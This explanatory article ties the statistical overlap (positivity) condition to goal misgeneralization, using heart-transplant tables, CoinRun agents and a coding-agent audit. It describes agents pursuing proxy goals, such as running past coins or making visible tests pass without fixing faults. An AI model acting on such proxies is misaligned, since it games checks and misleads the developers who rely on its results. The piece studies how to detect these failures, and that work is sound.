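# Overlap violations in training data as a cause of goal misgeneralization

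## Overlap and goal misgeneralization: the two ideas

Overlap, also known as positivity, is a condition on data from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions on outcomes. It holds when every combination of values that an analyst wants to compare has a probability above zero. A drug study, for instance, needs people who took the drug and people who did not, among both the old and the young. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its developers intended. The two ideas come from separate literatures, but they are connected because training data often lack the situations in which the intended goal and some other goal would call for different behaviour. A statistician would call the same kind of gap in a medical dataset an overlap violation.

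### Causal effects and potential outcomes

A patient called Zeus receives a new heart and dies five days later. The transplant caused his death if he would have survived without it, but nobody observed whether he would have. Hernán and Robins (2020) use this example in *Causal Inference* to introduce potential outcomes, the outcomes a person would have under each available treatment. Let A be 1 for a patient who receives the transplant and 0 for one who does not, and let Y be 1 for death and 0 for survival. Y(1) is the outcome the patient would have with the transplant, and Y(0) is the outcome without it. The transplant has a causal effect on a patient if Y(1) and Y(0) differ.

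Each patient experiences only one of the two outcomes, so individual effects can almost never be determined. Researchers instead estimate the average effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], which is the mean outcome if everyone in a population received the treatment minus the mean if no one did. Both means are hypothetical, and the data available to estimate them come from different people, some treated and some not. If doctors give heart transplants to the sickest patients, the recipients may die more often than other patients because they were already sicker, rather than because of the operation.

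The usual remedy is to divide patients into groups by some characteristic L, such as how ill they were at the start, compare treated with untreated patients inside each group, and average the differences over the groups in proportion to their size. This procedure, called standardization, gives the causal effect only under certain assumptions. Consistency requires that a patient who received treatment a shows the outcome Y(a), which requires a clear definition of the treatment. Exchangeability requires that treated and untreated patients in the same group would have had the same average outcome under the same treatment. Positivity requires that every group contains both treated and untreated patients. Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, adds that the analyst must have measured the variables without error.

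### The formal condition

In symbols, positivity holds if

P(A=a | L=l) > 0

for every treatment a under comparison and every group l that occurs in the target population, meaning the people about whom the analyst wants to draw a conclusion. With two treatment options, the share of treated patients in each group must lie strictly between 0 and 1.

Overlap is required only within the population being studied, and only for the variables the analyst needs to adjust for. A study confined to patients in critical condition needs no overlap among other patients. Hernán and Robins give the example of blue eyes. Eye colour neither predicts death nor influences who receives a heart transplant, so the analyst has no reason to adjust for it, and a lack of untreated patients with blue eyes would not be a problem. The analyst therefore has to know which variables matter to the comparison before looking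 for gaps.

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, show where the condition enters the argument. The mean outcome under treatment a takes three steps to reach from the data, with each sum running over all groups l:

E[Y(a)] = Σ E[Y(a) | L=l] × P(L=l)

= Σ E[Y(a) | A=a, L=l] × P(L=l)

= Σ E[Y | A=a, L=l] × P(L=l)

The top line splits the overall mean into group means. The middle line replaces the average over everyone in a group with the average over those members who received a. Exchangeability justifies this replacement, and positivity guarantees that such members exist. Consistency then lets the analyst replace the potential outcome with the observed outcome Y. If nobody in some group received a, E[Y | A=a, L=l] is the average of an empty set, and the sum is undefined.

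### A table with an empty cell

Hernán and Robins use an invented study of twenty patients, some of whom were in critical condition before treatment. The middle column below gives their data. In the right-hand column, the only change is that doctors give every critical patient a new heart, and two thirds of those patients still die.

| Condition and treatment | Deaths, original data | Deaths, if all critical patients receive a transplant |
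|---|---|---|
| Not critical, no transplant | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Not critical, transplant | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Critical, no transplant | 2 of 3 | no patients |
| Critical, transplant | 6 of 9 | 8 of 12 |

In the original data, transplants have an average effect of zero on the risk of death. They look harmful in the overall comparison because 7 of the 13 patients with transplants died (54%), against 3 of the 7 without (43%). But the risk was 1/4 among the eight patients who were not critical and 2/3 among the twelve who were, with or without a transplant. The standardized risk is therefore 8/20 × 1/4 + 12/20 × 2/3 = 0.5 in both cases.

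With the altered data, the risk under transplantation is still 0.5, because both groups contain patients who had the operation. But the analyst can no longer compute the risk if nobody had received a transplant, which is now 8/20 × 1/4 + 12/20 × (unknown). This risk could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on how the critical patients would have fared without a new heart, so the transplant could on average prevent deaths or cause them. The analyst can still compute the effect among the noncritical patients, and it is zero.

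Standard software will still produce an estimate. A linear regression with one term for treatment and one for condition returns an effect of exactly zero here, because it applies the effect among the non-critical patients to everybody. Labrecque describes the same problem with a fictitious prenatal programme that only tertiary hospitals (specialist referral centres) had adopted. The regression finds no effect, and its user concludes that the programme is useless everywhere, although the estimate applies only to tertiary hospitals. Another common method weights each patient by one over the probability of the treatment they received. Applied in its simplest form to the altered table, it gives a risk of 0.5 with transplants and 0.1 without, an apparent increase of 40 percentage points. As Hernán and Robins explain, the weighted comparison loses its causal meaning because it compares two different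 groups of people. The two methods therefore give very different estimates for the same twenty patients, and examining those patients further could not show which estimate is closer to the truth.

### Structural and random violations

A cell can be empty for different reasons, and the reason determines what an analyst can do about it. Westreich and Cole drew the main distinction in a 2010 commentary, and Zivich and colleagues later restated it in terms of deterministic and stochastic positivity. Hernán and Robins call the two kinds of violation structural and random.

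A structural violation occurs when the process that generates the data cannot produce the combination. Suppose somebody wants to know the average effect of hysterectomy, the surgical removal of the uterus, on heart disease among all adults, and adjusts for sex. People born without a uterus cannot have the operation, so their probability of treatment is zero, and adding participants would not fill the cell. The question itself is flawed, since it asks what would happen if people without a uterus had theirs removed. Chatton and Lefebvre (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, trace structural violations to a badly defined target population and hold that no statistical procedure can repair them. Hernán and Robins give a less obviously absurd example, studies of chemicals to which people are exposed only at work. People who are off work tend to be sicker, so the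 analyst must adjust for being off work, yet nobody in that group can be exposed.

A random violation occurs when the combination could have appeared in the data but, by chance, did not. In a study of 1,566 smokers that Hernán and Robins analyse, four participants were white women aged 66, and none of them quit smoking. Nothing prevents a woman of 66 from quitting, and some of the women aged 65 and 69 did. A larger sample would probably fill the gap. Otherwise, a statistical model can estimate the missing probability from women of nearby ages, if the analyst assumes that the probability changes smoothly with age. But when a variable is continuous, such as exact age, some values will lack one treatment or the other however large the sample is, as Zivich and colleagues note.

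It is impossible to tell from the data alone which kind of violation they contain. Zivich and colleagues give a table where one group has fifteen members, all of them treated, and describe two populations that could have produced it. In one population, members of that group cannot go untreated. In the other, each has a 1 in 100 chance of going untreated, and the sample was "unlucky", though about 86% of samples of fifteen would contain no untreated member at those odds. Deciding between the two explanations requires background knowledge of how people came to receive the treatment.

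This distinction corresponds to the one between identification and estimation. An effect is identified if unlimited data of the given kind, together with stated assumptions, determine its value uniquely. Estimation concerns how close we can get to that value with finite data. In the original heart study, 7 of 13 patients with transplants died, and the conventional 95% confidence interval for their risk runs from 27% to 81%. This is an estimation problem, so recruiting more patients would shrink the interval. But if doctors always operate on critical patients, the range from 0.1 to 0.7 in the altered table will be just as wide with twenty million patients as with twenty. Statisticians call a quantity partially identified when unlimited data narrow it to a set or an interval but not to a single value.

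Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* that structural violations can leave the average effect unidentifiable, while random violations make its estimate unstable. An analyst may still estimate the effect despite a structural violation by assuming, for example, that a treatment works equally well in every group. The estimate then depends on that assumption, and the analyst cannot use the data to check it where overlap is missing.

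A near-violation is a combination that does occur, but so rarely that estimates barely reflect it. For example, doctors do not knowingly give penicillin to patients who are allergic to it, but some do so by mistake, so the probability is above zero and a large enough dataset would contain some cases. The weighting method counts a patient whose treatment had a probability of 1 in 100 as a hundred patients, so a single unusual recovery can greatly change the result. Zivich and colleagues therefore require the probability to stay above a small positive threshold, and they let people who know the subject judge what is too rare.

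### Goals in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and giving it numerical rewards. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. Developers usually generate many versions of the environment, often called levels, which differ in layout and starting position. The training distribution specifies how likely each level is to appear during training, and its support is the set of situations with a probability above zero. Training improves the average reward over this distribution, so how the policy would act in a situation outside the support has no effect on that average.

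*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses "goal" to mean a reward function, which scores what happens in the environment. Two goals can therefore be compared in the same environment. The intended goal is the objective the developer wants the agent to pursue. A proxy goal is a different objective that favours the same behaviour in all or nearly all training situations. A distinguishing situation is one in which pursuing the proxy goal scores worse on the intended goal, and training discourages the proxy only in these situations.

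In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player only for reaching a coin. During training, they always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they then moved it to random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

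Goal misgeneralization, in their definition, occurs when an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward function. An agent that fell into pits or stood still would also earn little, but that would be a failure of capability. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that showed both failures. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its visual input upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner through the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe them. Its reward fell well below zero, whereas an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually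 ends with 0 or 1.

The two definitions differ somewhat. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they test by whether a little further tuning would make it perform well, and includes systems trained without reinforcement learning. They count an agent as pursuing a goal if it behaves in a way that achieves the goal, whether or not it represents the goal internally or desires it. This lets someone who can observe only behaviour use the definition.

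Misgeneralization also differs from giving the agent the wrong reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates goal misspecification, in which the goal given to a system only imperfectly captures what the developer wants, from goal misgeneralization, in which the system learns the wrong general lesson from its training data. The reward in CoinRun was correct in every training level. The fault lay in the choice of levels, so a developer could not have found it by checking the reward function.

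Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and there must be a proxy that tracks the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. They consider these weak requirements that most realistic tasks meet, but stress that meeting both does not guarantee that an agent will learn the proxy. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the extreme case in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. If the goals diverge sharply elsewhere, and the training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, then it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. They do not estimate how likely this is.

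Agents trained under such conditions can still behave as if they had definite preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes that held one object, then tested them in mazes that held two. Nothing in the training objective constrained the choice between the objects. Yet they could assign each object a single score per agent and correctly predict which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. The reward alone therefore did not determine the agents' preferences. If training never distinguishes between two candidate goals, what can anyone know about the goal the agent acquired?

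## How the overlap condition applies to training data

How much we can know about an agent's goal depends first on which situations its training contained. The altered heart study had no critical patients without a transplant. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the end, so the training data didn't show whether the agent would be rewarded for reaching a coin elsewhere or for reaching the end without a coin. The two gaps have the same form, and each term of the statistical problem has a counterpart in the training problem.

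### Translating the terms

The treatment corresponds to the feature meant to define the goal, and the covariate group corresponds to the rest of the situation, including the proxy feature. The outcome corresponds to the reward, and the target population corresponds to the situations the agent will meet in deployment (use after training).

| Causal study | Training data | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Feature meant to define the goal | Whether the agent touches the coin |
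| Covariate group | Rest of the situation, including the proxy feature | Whether the agent reaches the end of the level, and the layout |
| Outcome | Reward | Points earned in the level |
| Treatment effect | Difference the feature makes to the reward if all else stays the same | Extra points for touching the coin |
| Study population | Training situations | Levels with the coin at the end |
| Target population | Deployment situations | Levels with the coin anywhere |
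| Overlap | Every combination that can occur in deployment has positive probability in training | Training includes coins away from the end, and ends without a coin |

Other researchers have made parts of this translation. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the texts shown to a human judge as treatments and the judge's preference as the outcome. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies the same terms to the whole development of language models, where the treatment may be a mixture of training data and the outcome may be the finished model's performance.

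*Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* (Johansson, Shalit and colleagues, 2020) describes an exact correspondence between estimating potential outcomes and domain adaptation. In domain adaptation, a model learns from labelled examples in one setting and must predict the labels in another, where only the inputs are available. The missing label corresponds to the outcome a patient would have had under the other treatment. Both problems require an assumption that connects the observed data to the missing data. In the medical case, this assumption is exchangeability. In domain adaptation, it is that the same input has the same label in both settings. For an agent's goal, it is that the intended reward for a given situation does not change between training and deployment.

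### The condition

Applying a study's result to a different population takes two overlap conditions, which Scelo, Zugna and colleagues (2024), in *Transporting results in an observational epidemiology setting*, write out separately. With S = 1 for people in the study, A for the treatment and Z for the covariates, they are

P(A=a | Z=z, S=1) > 0 for every treatment a and every group z in the study

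P(S=1 | Z=z) > 0 for every group z in the target population.

The upper line is the condition already given for a single study. The lower line requires each group in the target population to have some chance of entering the study. For training data the two combine into one. If g is the value of the goal-defining feature and x is the rest of the situation, then

if P_deployment(g, x) > 0, then P_training(g, x) > 0.

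The overlap condition requires that anything that can occur in deployment has positive probability in training. Whether a gap in the training data matters therefore depends on deployment. If every level the agent will ever meet has its coin at the end, an agent that runs to the end will do as well as one that seeks coins, and the lack of training levels with the coin elsewhere does no harm.

The overlap condition does not require frequencies to match. Scelo and colleagues used a cohort of 4,052 pregnancies in the Italian region of Piedmont to draw conclusions about all births there in 2019. Mothers with little education made up 4.2% of the cohort and 25.2% of the regional register. This difference did not violate the condition, because the cohort still included some of these mothers. Johansson and colleagues call having similar frequencies "balance" and distinguish this from overlap, which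 concerns only whether a combination occurs at all.

Taken literally, the overlap condition would almost always fail, because a generated level or a written answer hardly ever occurs twice. For texts, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require overlap only among the features that determine the reward, such as truthfulness and length. A model can then evaluate a new text based on old texts with the same features. This works only if the list of features is complete, so anyone checking a training distribution has to decide which features could matter before counting combinations. Nobody can separate the effects of two listed features that are perfectly correlated, but if the correlation is strong and imperfect, a large amount of data may be enough to separate them.

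### A worked example

Suppose an analyst has records of 10,000 training levels but cannot read the code that computes the reward. The analyst assumes that it has the form

reward = a × (coin) + b × (end of level),

where "coin" is 1 if the agent touched the coin and 0 otherwise, and "end of level" is 1 if the agent reached the end. A level stops as soon as either happens, or when the agent falls into a pit. The third column of the table gives the records when the coin is always at the end. For the fourth, the developer has moved the coin elsewhere in 200 of the levels.

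| Coin | End of level | Coin always at the end | Coin moved in 200 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 levels, reward 0 | 1,000 levels, reward 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 9,000 levels, reward 10 | 8,820 levels, reward 10 |
| 1 | 0 | no levels | 120 levels, reward 10 |
| 0 | 1 | no levels | 60 levels, reward 0 |

When the coin is always at the end, the failed levels give the equation 0 = 0 and the completed ones give a + b = 10. The pair (10, 0), which rewards only the coin, fits every record. So do (0, 10), which rewards only reaching the end, and every pair on the line between them, such as (5, 5). The values of a and b are therefore only partially identified, and would remain so after ten million levels. This is a structural violation, because the program that generates the levels never puts a coin anywhere else. The developer can remove it by changing the program. Moving the coin in 200 levels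 adds two equations, a = 10 and b = 0.

One of these equations would have been enough, since a + b = 10 gives the other. But this assumes that the two contributions add up. The true rule might instead give 10 points only for a coin at the end, which also fits all the original records. To rule this out, the analyst needs levels in which the agent touches a coin away from the end. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their conditions, including overlap, are sufficient for identification but not strictly necessary. An assumption such as additivity can replace the records missing from an empty cell.

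*What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) proves that overlap cannot be dropped without an assumption that restricts how outcomes are distributed. The proof needs only two different outcome values that would both go unrecorded for people with the same characteristics. In the coin example, a moved coin might be worth 0 or 10, and the original records would be the same either way. *Learning to Test* (2026), a paper on detecting instability in dynamical systems, proves a version of this result for deployment. If deployment puts enough probability outside the training support, two systems that differ there can produce identical training data, and the data cannot distinguish them without an assumption that links training and deployment.

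The 200 levels determine the values of a and b, but they have much less influence on the agent's behaviour. An agent that always runs to the end and gets there collects the reward in 9,800 levels and misses it in the other 200, so it earns 98% of the maximum. The data nearly violate the overlap condition, and a training method that stops slightly short of the optimum may leave the agent's behaviour unchanged.

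### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the levels that matter by comparing policies instead of tabulating rewards. Let R be the intended goal and R̃ the proxy goal, and let V^R(π; θ) be the expected total reward of policy π in level θ, scored by R, with later rewards counting for less. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

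argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ), with both maxima taken over all policies π.

In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy also gets the best possible score on the intended goal, so training there never discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy optimally. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy scores more than C below the best possible score on the intended goal. If C is zero, every level is one of these two types. If C is larger, some levels are neither, because policies that are optimal for the proxy can fall short on the intended goal there, but never by more than C.

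The words "at least one" matter because training in a distinguishing level may not correct every mouse that has learned the wrong goal. For example, suppose a mouse should find cheese in a maze but has learned to go to the top-left corner. Two equally short routes lead to the corner, and the cheese lies on one of them. A corner-seeking mouse that takes the other route misses the cheese, so the level is distinguishing. But a corner-seeking mouse that takes the route with the cheese still gets it, so training in this level would not correct that mouse. For this reason, the full name in the paper is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing".

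Filling an empty cell may not be enough to discourage the proxy. Suppose the developer removes the coin from 200 levels instead of moving it. The analyst now sees levels in which the agent reaches the end and earns nothing, and concludes that b = 0. But in a level without a coin, every policy earns nothing under the intended goal, so every policy is optimal, including running to the end. The level is therefore non-distinguishing under the definition, and training in it gives no policy an advantage over another, even though the analyst can learn from it that the end is worthless. To discourage the proxy, the developer has to provide levels in which running to the end means giving up a coin.

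Abdel Sadek and colleagues then model the shift from training to deployment as an increase in the probability of C-distinguishing levels, from α to β. All other levels are non-distinguishing. In the example, α rises from 0 to 0.02 when the developer moves the coin in 200 levels. If coins are placed randomly in deployment, β is close to 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy can be exactly optimal in training when α is 0, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it can be nearly optimal when α is small.

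### Ambiguous environments and the impossibility lemma

Friedl and colleagues start from the stricter condition of "goal-environment ambiguity", in which the goal that training rewards, U, and another goal, Ũ, have exactly the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. One of their examples is a language model that learns to tell correct code from incorrect code using an engineer's labels. If the engineer never errs in training, predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict earn the same reward. The combination missing from the training data is faulty code that the engineer would approve.

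Ambiguity does no damage if the two goals also agree everywhere else, so Friedl and colleagues add a second condition, that Ũ diverges substantially from U. This holds if, under some distribution, every policy that maximizes Ũ is very suboptimal for U, meaning that its expected score on U is far below the maximum. They do not quantify "far below", whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the constant C.

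By the impossibility lemma, if both conditions hold and the training method may output any agent that is optimal for U in training, it may output one that misgeneralizes its goal. The proof constructs such an agent:

1. Take an agent that maximizes Ũ under every distribution, inside and outside training.
2. Because the environment is ambiguous, this agent's behaviour is also optimal for U throughout training.
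3. The training method may output any agent with that property, so it may output this one.
4. Because Ũ diverges substantially from U, there is a distribution outside training under which the agent does very badly on U while remaining fully capable of pursuing Ũ.

In CoinRun, the constructed agent runs to the end of every level. Step 2 uses only half of the ambiguity condition, namely that whatever is optimal for Ũ is optimal for U. The argument therefore also covers training sets that contain only non-distinguishing levels, such as a mix of levels with the coin at the end and levels without a coin, provided the agent can see which level it is in.

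The argument depends on the training method being indifferent among agents that do equally well. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Their counterexample is a method that continues until the agent passes some capability threshold, and so favours agents that pass over agents that fail. Such a threshold would not help in CoinRun, because an agent that seeks coins and one that runs to the end would both pass any test made of training levels.

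If the premise is false, the lemma no longer applies, but a training method that favours some agents over others may favour the wrong ones. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on CoinRun generally ignored the coin once it had moved, which suggests that the two goals were not equally likely. A developer could rely on the premise being false only if they knew which goal the method favours. The training rewards are the same for both goals, so the developer would have to learn this by studying the method's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Since indifference depends on what the developers know, such research could make the premise false without any change to the training.

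### Three separate questions

Discussions of goal misgeneralization can easily run together three questions that have different answers and need different evidence.

Whether the reward differs between the two goals depends on the training distribution and the reward function. One can check this before training begins by looking for any training situation where pursuing the proxy earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal. Both formal definitions above address this question, as does the overlap condition.

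If the rewards do not differ, which goal training produces depends on the network, the training algorithm and chance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they characterize the possibility of goal misgeneralization "rather than modeling inductive bias". An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end could still turn out to seek coins. Training could also yield the proxy even though the rewards do differ, as the example of the agent that earns 98% of the maximum shows.

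An observer who watches agents only in the original levels can't tell which goal they learned, because both kinds of agent do the same thing there. If the observer can move the coin, the difference may show within a minute, which is how Langosco and colleagues discovered it. The observer can thus learn from a test what the agent could not have learned from its training.

An observer without such tests also faces an overlap problem. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has correctly learned how well each works. An observer who knows this wants to predict which treatment the AI will choose for patients given a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. In training, 40% of patients had that level naturally. The data do not show how the other 60% would respond if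 a drug brought them to it, and the AI could hold different beliefs about their response. The paper gives two possible internal models for the AI, both consistent with everything observed. With one, the AI expects the first treatment to score 0.8 and the second 0.2, so it chooses the first. With the other, it expects scores of 0.4 and 0.8, so it chooses the second.

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows what the AI is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has adopted a proxy for the measured health outcome. They conclude that, without any assumption about how the proxy relates to that outcome, the observer can infer nothing about the AI's choices under new conditions.

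### Where the analogy is imperfect

The comparison with medical data breaks down in several places, sometimes to the developer's advantage.

The developer of a game knows what a coin in the middle of a level is worth even if no training level has one there, because the reward function covers that case. A doctor, by contrast, cannot know how a transplant patient would have fared without the operation. In the game, only the agent lacks the missing information. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train the agent on distinguishing levels once they have found them, and that the reward there is reliable, though they admit that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. In other settings, the developer lacks the information too. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers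 can check an answer about the temperature, but they have no record of sunshine and cannot directly reward a correct answer about it.

A second difference is that a reinforcement learning agent partly creates its own data, so the data change as it learns. Medical records also reflect the habits of the doctors who chose the treatments, but the records stay the same while the statistician analyses them. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) shows the effect in a T-shaped maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, then earns 1 for reaching the goal of that colour or loses 1 for reaching the other. It also loses 0.1 for each step. An agent that explores at random will sometimes see green and take the lower path. Once it has learned to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, that combination stops occurring. The agent can then infer the right goal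 from its position and forget the signal.

Suau and colleagues then tested trained agents in a maze with a patch of ice that made them slip from one path to the other. Performance dropped because agents that had slipped could no longer choose the correct goal. The agents' own routine had created the correlation in sound levels, whereas Langosco and colleagues had built the correlation between coin and end into theirs. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five earlier and later studies that report similar effects. Checking the level generator is therefore not enough to establish overlap. Even in the example with 200 moved coins, an agent that always ran straight to the end would never touch any of them, so the cell for coins away from the end would stay empty.

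A medical study also differs in that it usually seeks an average effect, so a small gap in overlap does limited damage. If critical patients made up 1% of a population, knowing nothing about their risk without a transplant would leave the average risk uncertain by at most one percentage point. Researchers can also restrict the study to groups where overlap holds, although, as *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out, this changes the quantity they are estimating. An agent's objective, by contrast, assigns a value to every situation. Restricting attention to the levels with the coin at the end gives a correct answer about those levels but leaves out the ones that prompted the question. An agent that pursues the wrong goal in 1% of situations does so completely in each of them, and those may be the situations with the most at stake.

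A function is easier to determine in one respect, because some differences between reward functions don't affect behaviour. Doubling a and b in the example would change every score but not the best policy. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that, similarly, in human preference data, adding an amount that depends only on the question to the scores of all its answers doesn't change which answer is preferred. The data therefore need to determine the goal only up to changes like these.

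Statisticians who extrapolate beyond their data have to choose a model. They assume, for instance, that one formula for the outcome holds both where overlap exists and where it fails, as *Augmented Weighted Estimators Dealing with Practical Positivity Violation to Causal inferences* describes. If the formula is right, the estimate approaches the true value despite the missing cases, and because the formula is explicit, others can dispute it. A neural network also produces some output in every situation it meets, but nobody wrote down the assumption behind that output. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the consequence in medical imaging, language processing and other fields, where the same training procedure can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training setting but can behave very differently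 in deployment.

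## Checking a training distribution for variables that do not vary

A developer can look for missing combinations before training an agent, using the training data and some knowledge of how the data were produced. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* notes that researchers can partly assess overlap from the data, but not exchangeability. Few researchers check for overlap, however. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* (Smit, Krijthe and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 studies that estimated the effects of treatments that change over time. Of these, 54 (68%) did not mention overlap, 5 mentioned it without reporting a check, and 20 (25%) reported some check for violations. The 31 reinforcement learning studies left out the causal assumptions more often than the others did, although they rely on the same ones.

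### The audit in order

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a coding agent on 10,000 tasks, each a program with a fault. The agent sees a few tests that came with the program. A hidden, far more thorough check, assumed to be always right, decides the reward.

1. Name the intended goal and its rivals. The intended goal is to repair the fault. One rival is to make the visible tests pass. A rival belongs on the list if pursuing it would earn nearly full reward in training, however odd it sounds.
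2. List the features on which the goals differ. Here these are whether the fault is repaired and whether the visible tests pass.
3. Cross-tabulate those features, counting how often each combination occurs in training.
4. Classify each empty or thin cell as a structural violation, a random violation or a near-violation. This means reading the code and instructions that produced the data, because the counts alone cannot settle it.
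5. Compare the table with expected deployment. A gap does harm only if deployment can contain the missing combination.

The company's table might look like this:

| Fault repaired | Visible tests pass | Training attempts | Expected share in deployment | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6,900 | 70% | Well covered |
| No | No | 3,097 | 22% | Well covered |
| No | Yes | 3 | 6% | Near-violation |
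| Yes | No | 0 | 2% | Structural violation |

The last row is empty because the developers had discarded every task whose model solution failed the visible tests. This was sensible because such tasks looked broken, but it removed the cases in which a correct repair fails the tests. More tasks from the same source would not restore these cases. In the third row, the reward does count against the rival goal, but in only three attempts out of 10,000. Research on medical data suggests that cells with so few attempts can be a serious problem. Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, simulated patients treated repeatedly and found that even minor near-violations could greatly increase the variance and bias of weighted estimates.

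The developers need to count tasks as well as attempts, because attempts depend on the agent too. A very capable agent might repair every fault and leave the third row empty, even if many tasks had inadequate visible tests. The developers can find those tasks by counting every task in which one goal can be met without the other, whatever the agent did. They also need the count of attempts, because an agent may stop producing combinations that the tasks still allow, as the agents that Suau and colleagues trained did in their maze. A table made at the start of training may therefore be wrong by the end.

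The expected shares in deployment have to come from outside the training data. A developer might take them from the logs of an earlier product or a small trial, or guess. A rough guess is often enough for the fifth step, since the main question is whether the share is zero.

### How often chance leaves a cell empty

If a combination has probability p in each independent draw, then n draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a combination with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and a sample of 10,000, this is

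(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

A sample in which the combination should appear once on average has a 37% chance of not containing it. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 30,000 draws.

The formula also gives an upper limit on how often something occurs when it has never been observed. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. With no sightings in 10,000 attempts, the 95% upper limit is therefore about 0.03%. The coding company expected the combination at a rate of 2% in deployment. If it had occurred at that rate in training, the chance of seeing none would have been 0.98^10,000, or about 1 in 10^88. The developers could therefore have inferred that something was keeping these cases out before they remembered the filter.

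An upper limit of 0.03% may still be too high to be reassuring. Over a million deployed tasks, it allows for 300 cases.

Both calculations assume independent draws. Ten thousand screenshots from twenty games amount to twenty draws of any feature that stays fixed during a game. The upper limit also applies only to a single cell chosen in advance. If someone inspects 1,000 cells, each with a true frequency of 1 in 10,000, they should expect about 370 to be empty in a sample of 10,000, even if the generator works correctly.

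The number of cells in a full cross-tabulation grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features with two values each make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cells. If a million situations fell into these cells at random, with every cell equally likely, about 39% of the cells would be empty. Real data are never spread this evenly, so they would leave more cells empty. A full cross-tabulation is therefore practical only for a handful of features. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* (Ring and Schomaker, 2025) likewise says that the method works only in sufficiently simple settings where the treatment has two values.

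### Coverage of pairs

One way to shrink the table is to check features two at a time. Twenty binary features form 190 pairs, and each pair has four combinations, which makes 760 cells instead of a million. Software testers have long worked this way, because a small number of interactions between components causes nearly all failures. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, applied the idea to training data. They measure

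(pairs of values in the deployment data that never occur in training) ÷ (all pairs of values in the deployment data).

The score is 0 if training covers every pair and 1 if it covers none. It measures how far training falls short of the overlap condition, using pairs instead of full combinations.

Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region in the compressed representation of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, the network recognised 49% of the images whose pairs of feature values had all occurred in training, but only 18% of those with at least one new pair. At 15 degrees, it recognised 96% and 81%. The overall score, which reflects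 the number of missing combinations, predicted accuracy much less well. It was 7% at both 15 and 75 degrees, although the network's accuracy was 95% at 15 degrees and 20% at 75. An auditor should therefore look at which combinations are missing and not rely on how many there are.

Checking pairs of features can also miss a gap completely. If a third feature equals 1 exactly when the first two differ, all four combinations still occur for every pair, so the score is perfect. But only four of the eight possible triples occur, because any two of the features determine the third.

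### Predicting the intended feature from everything else

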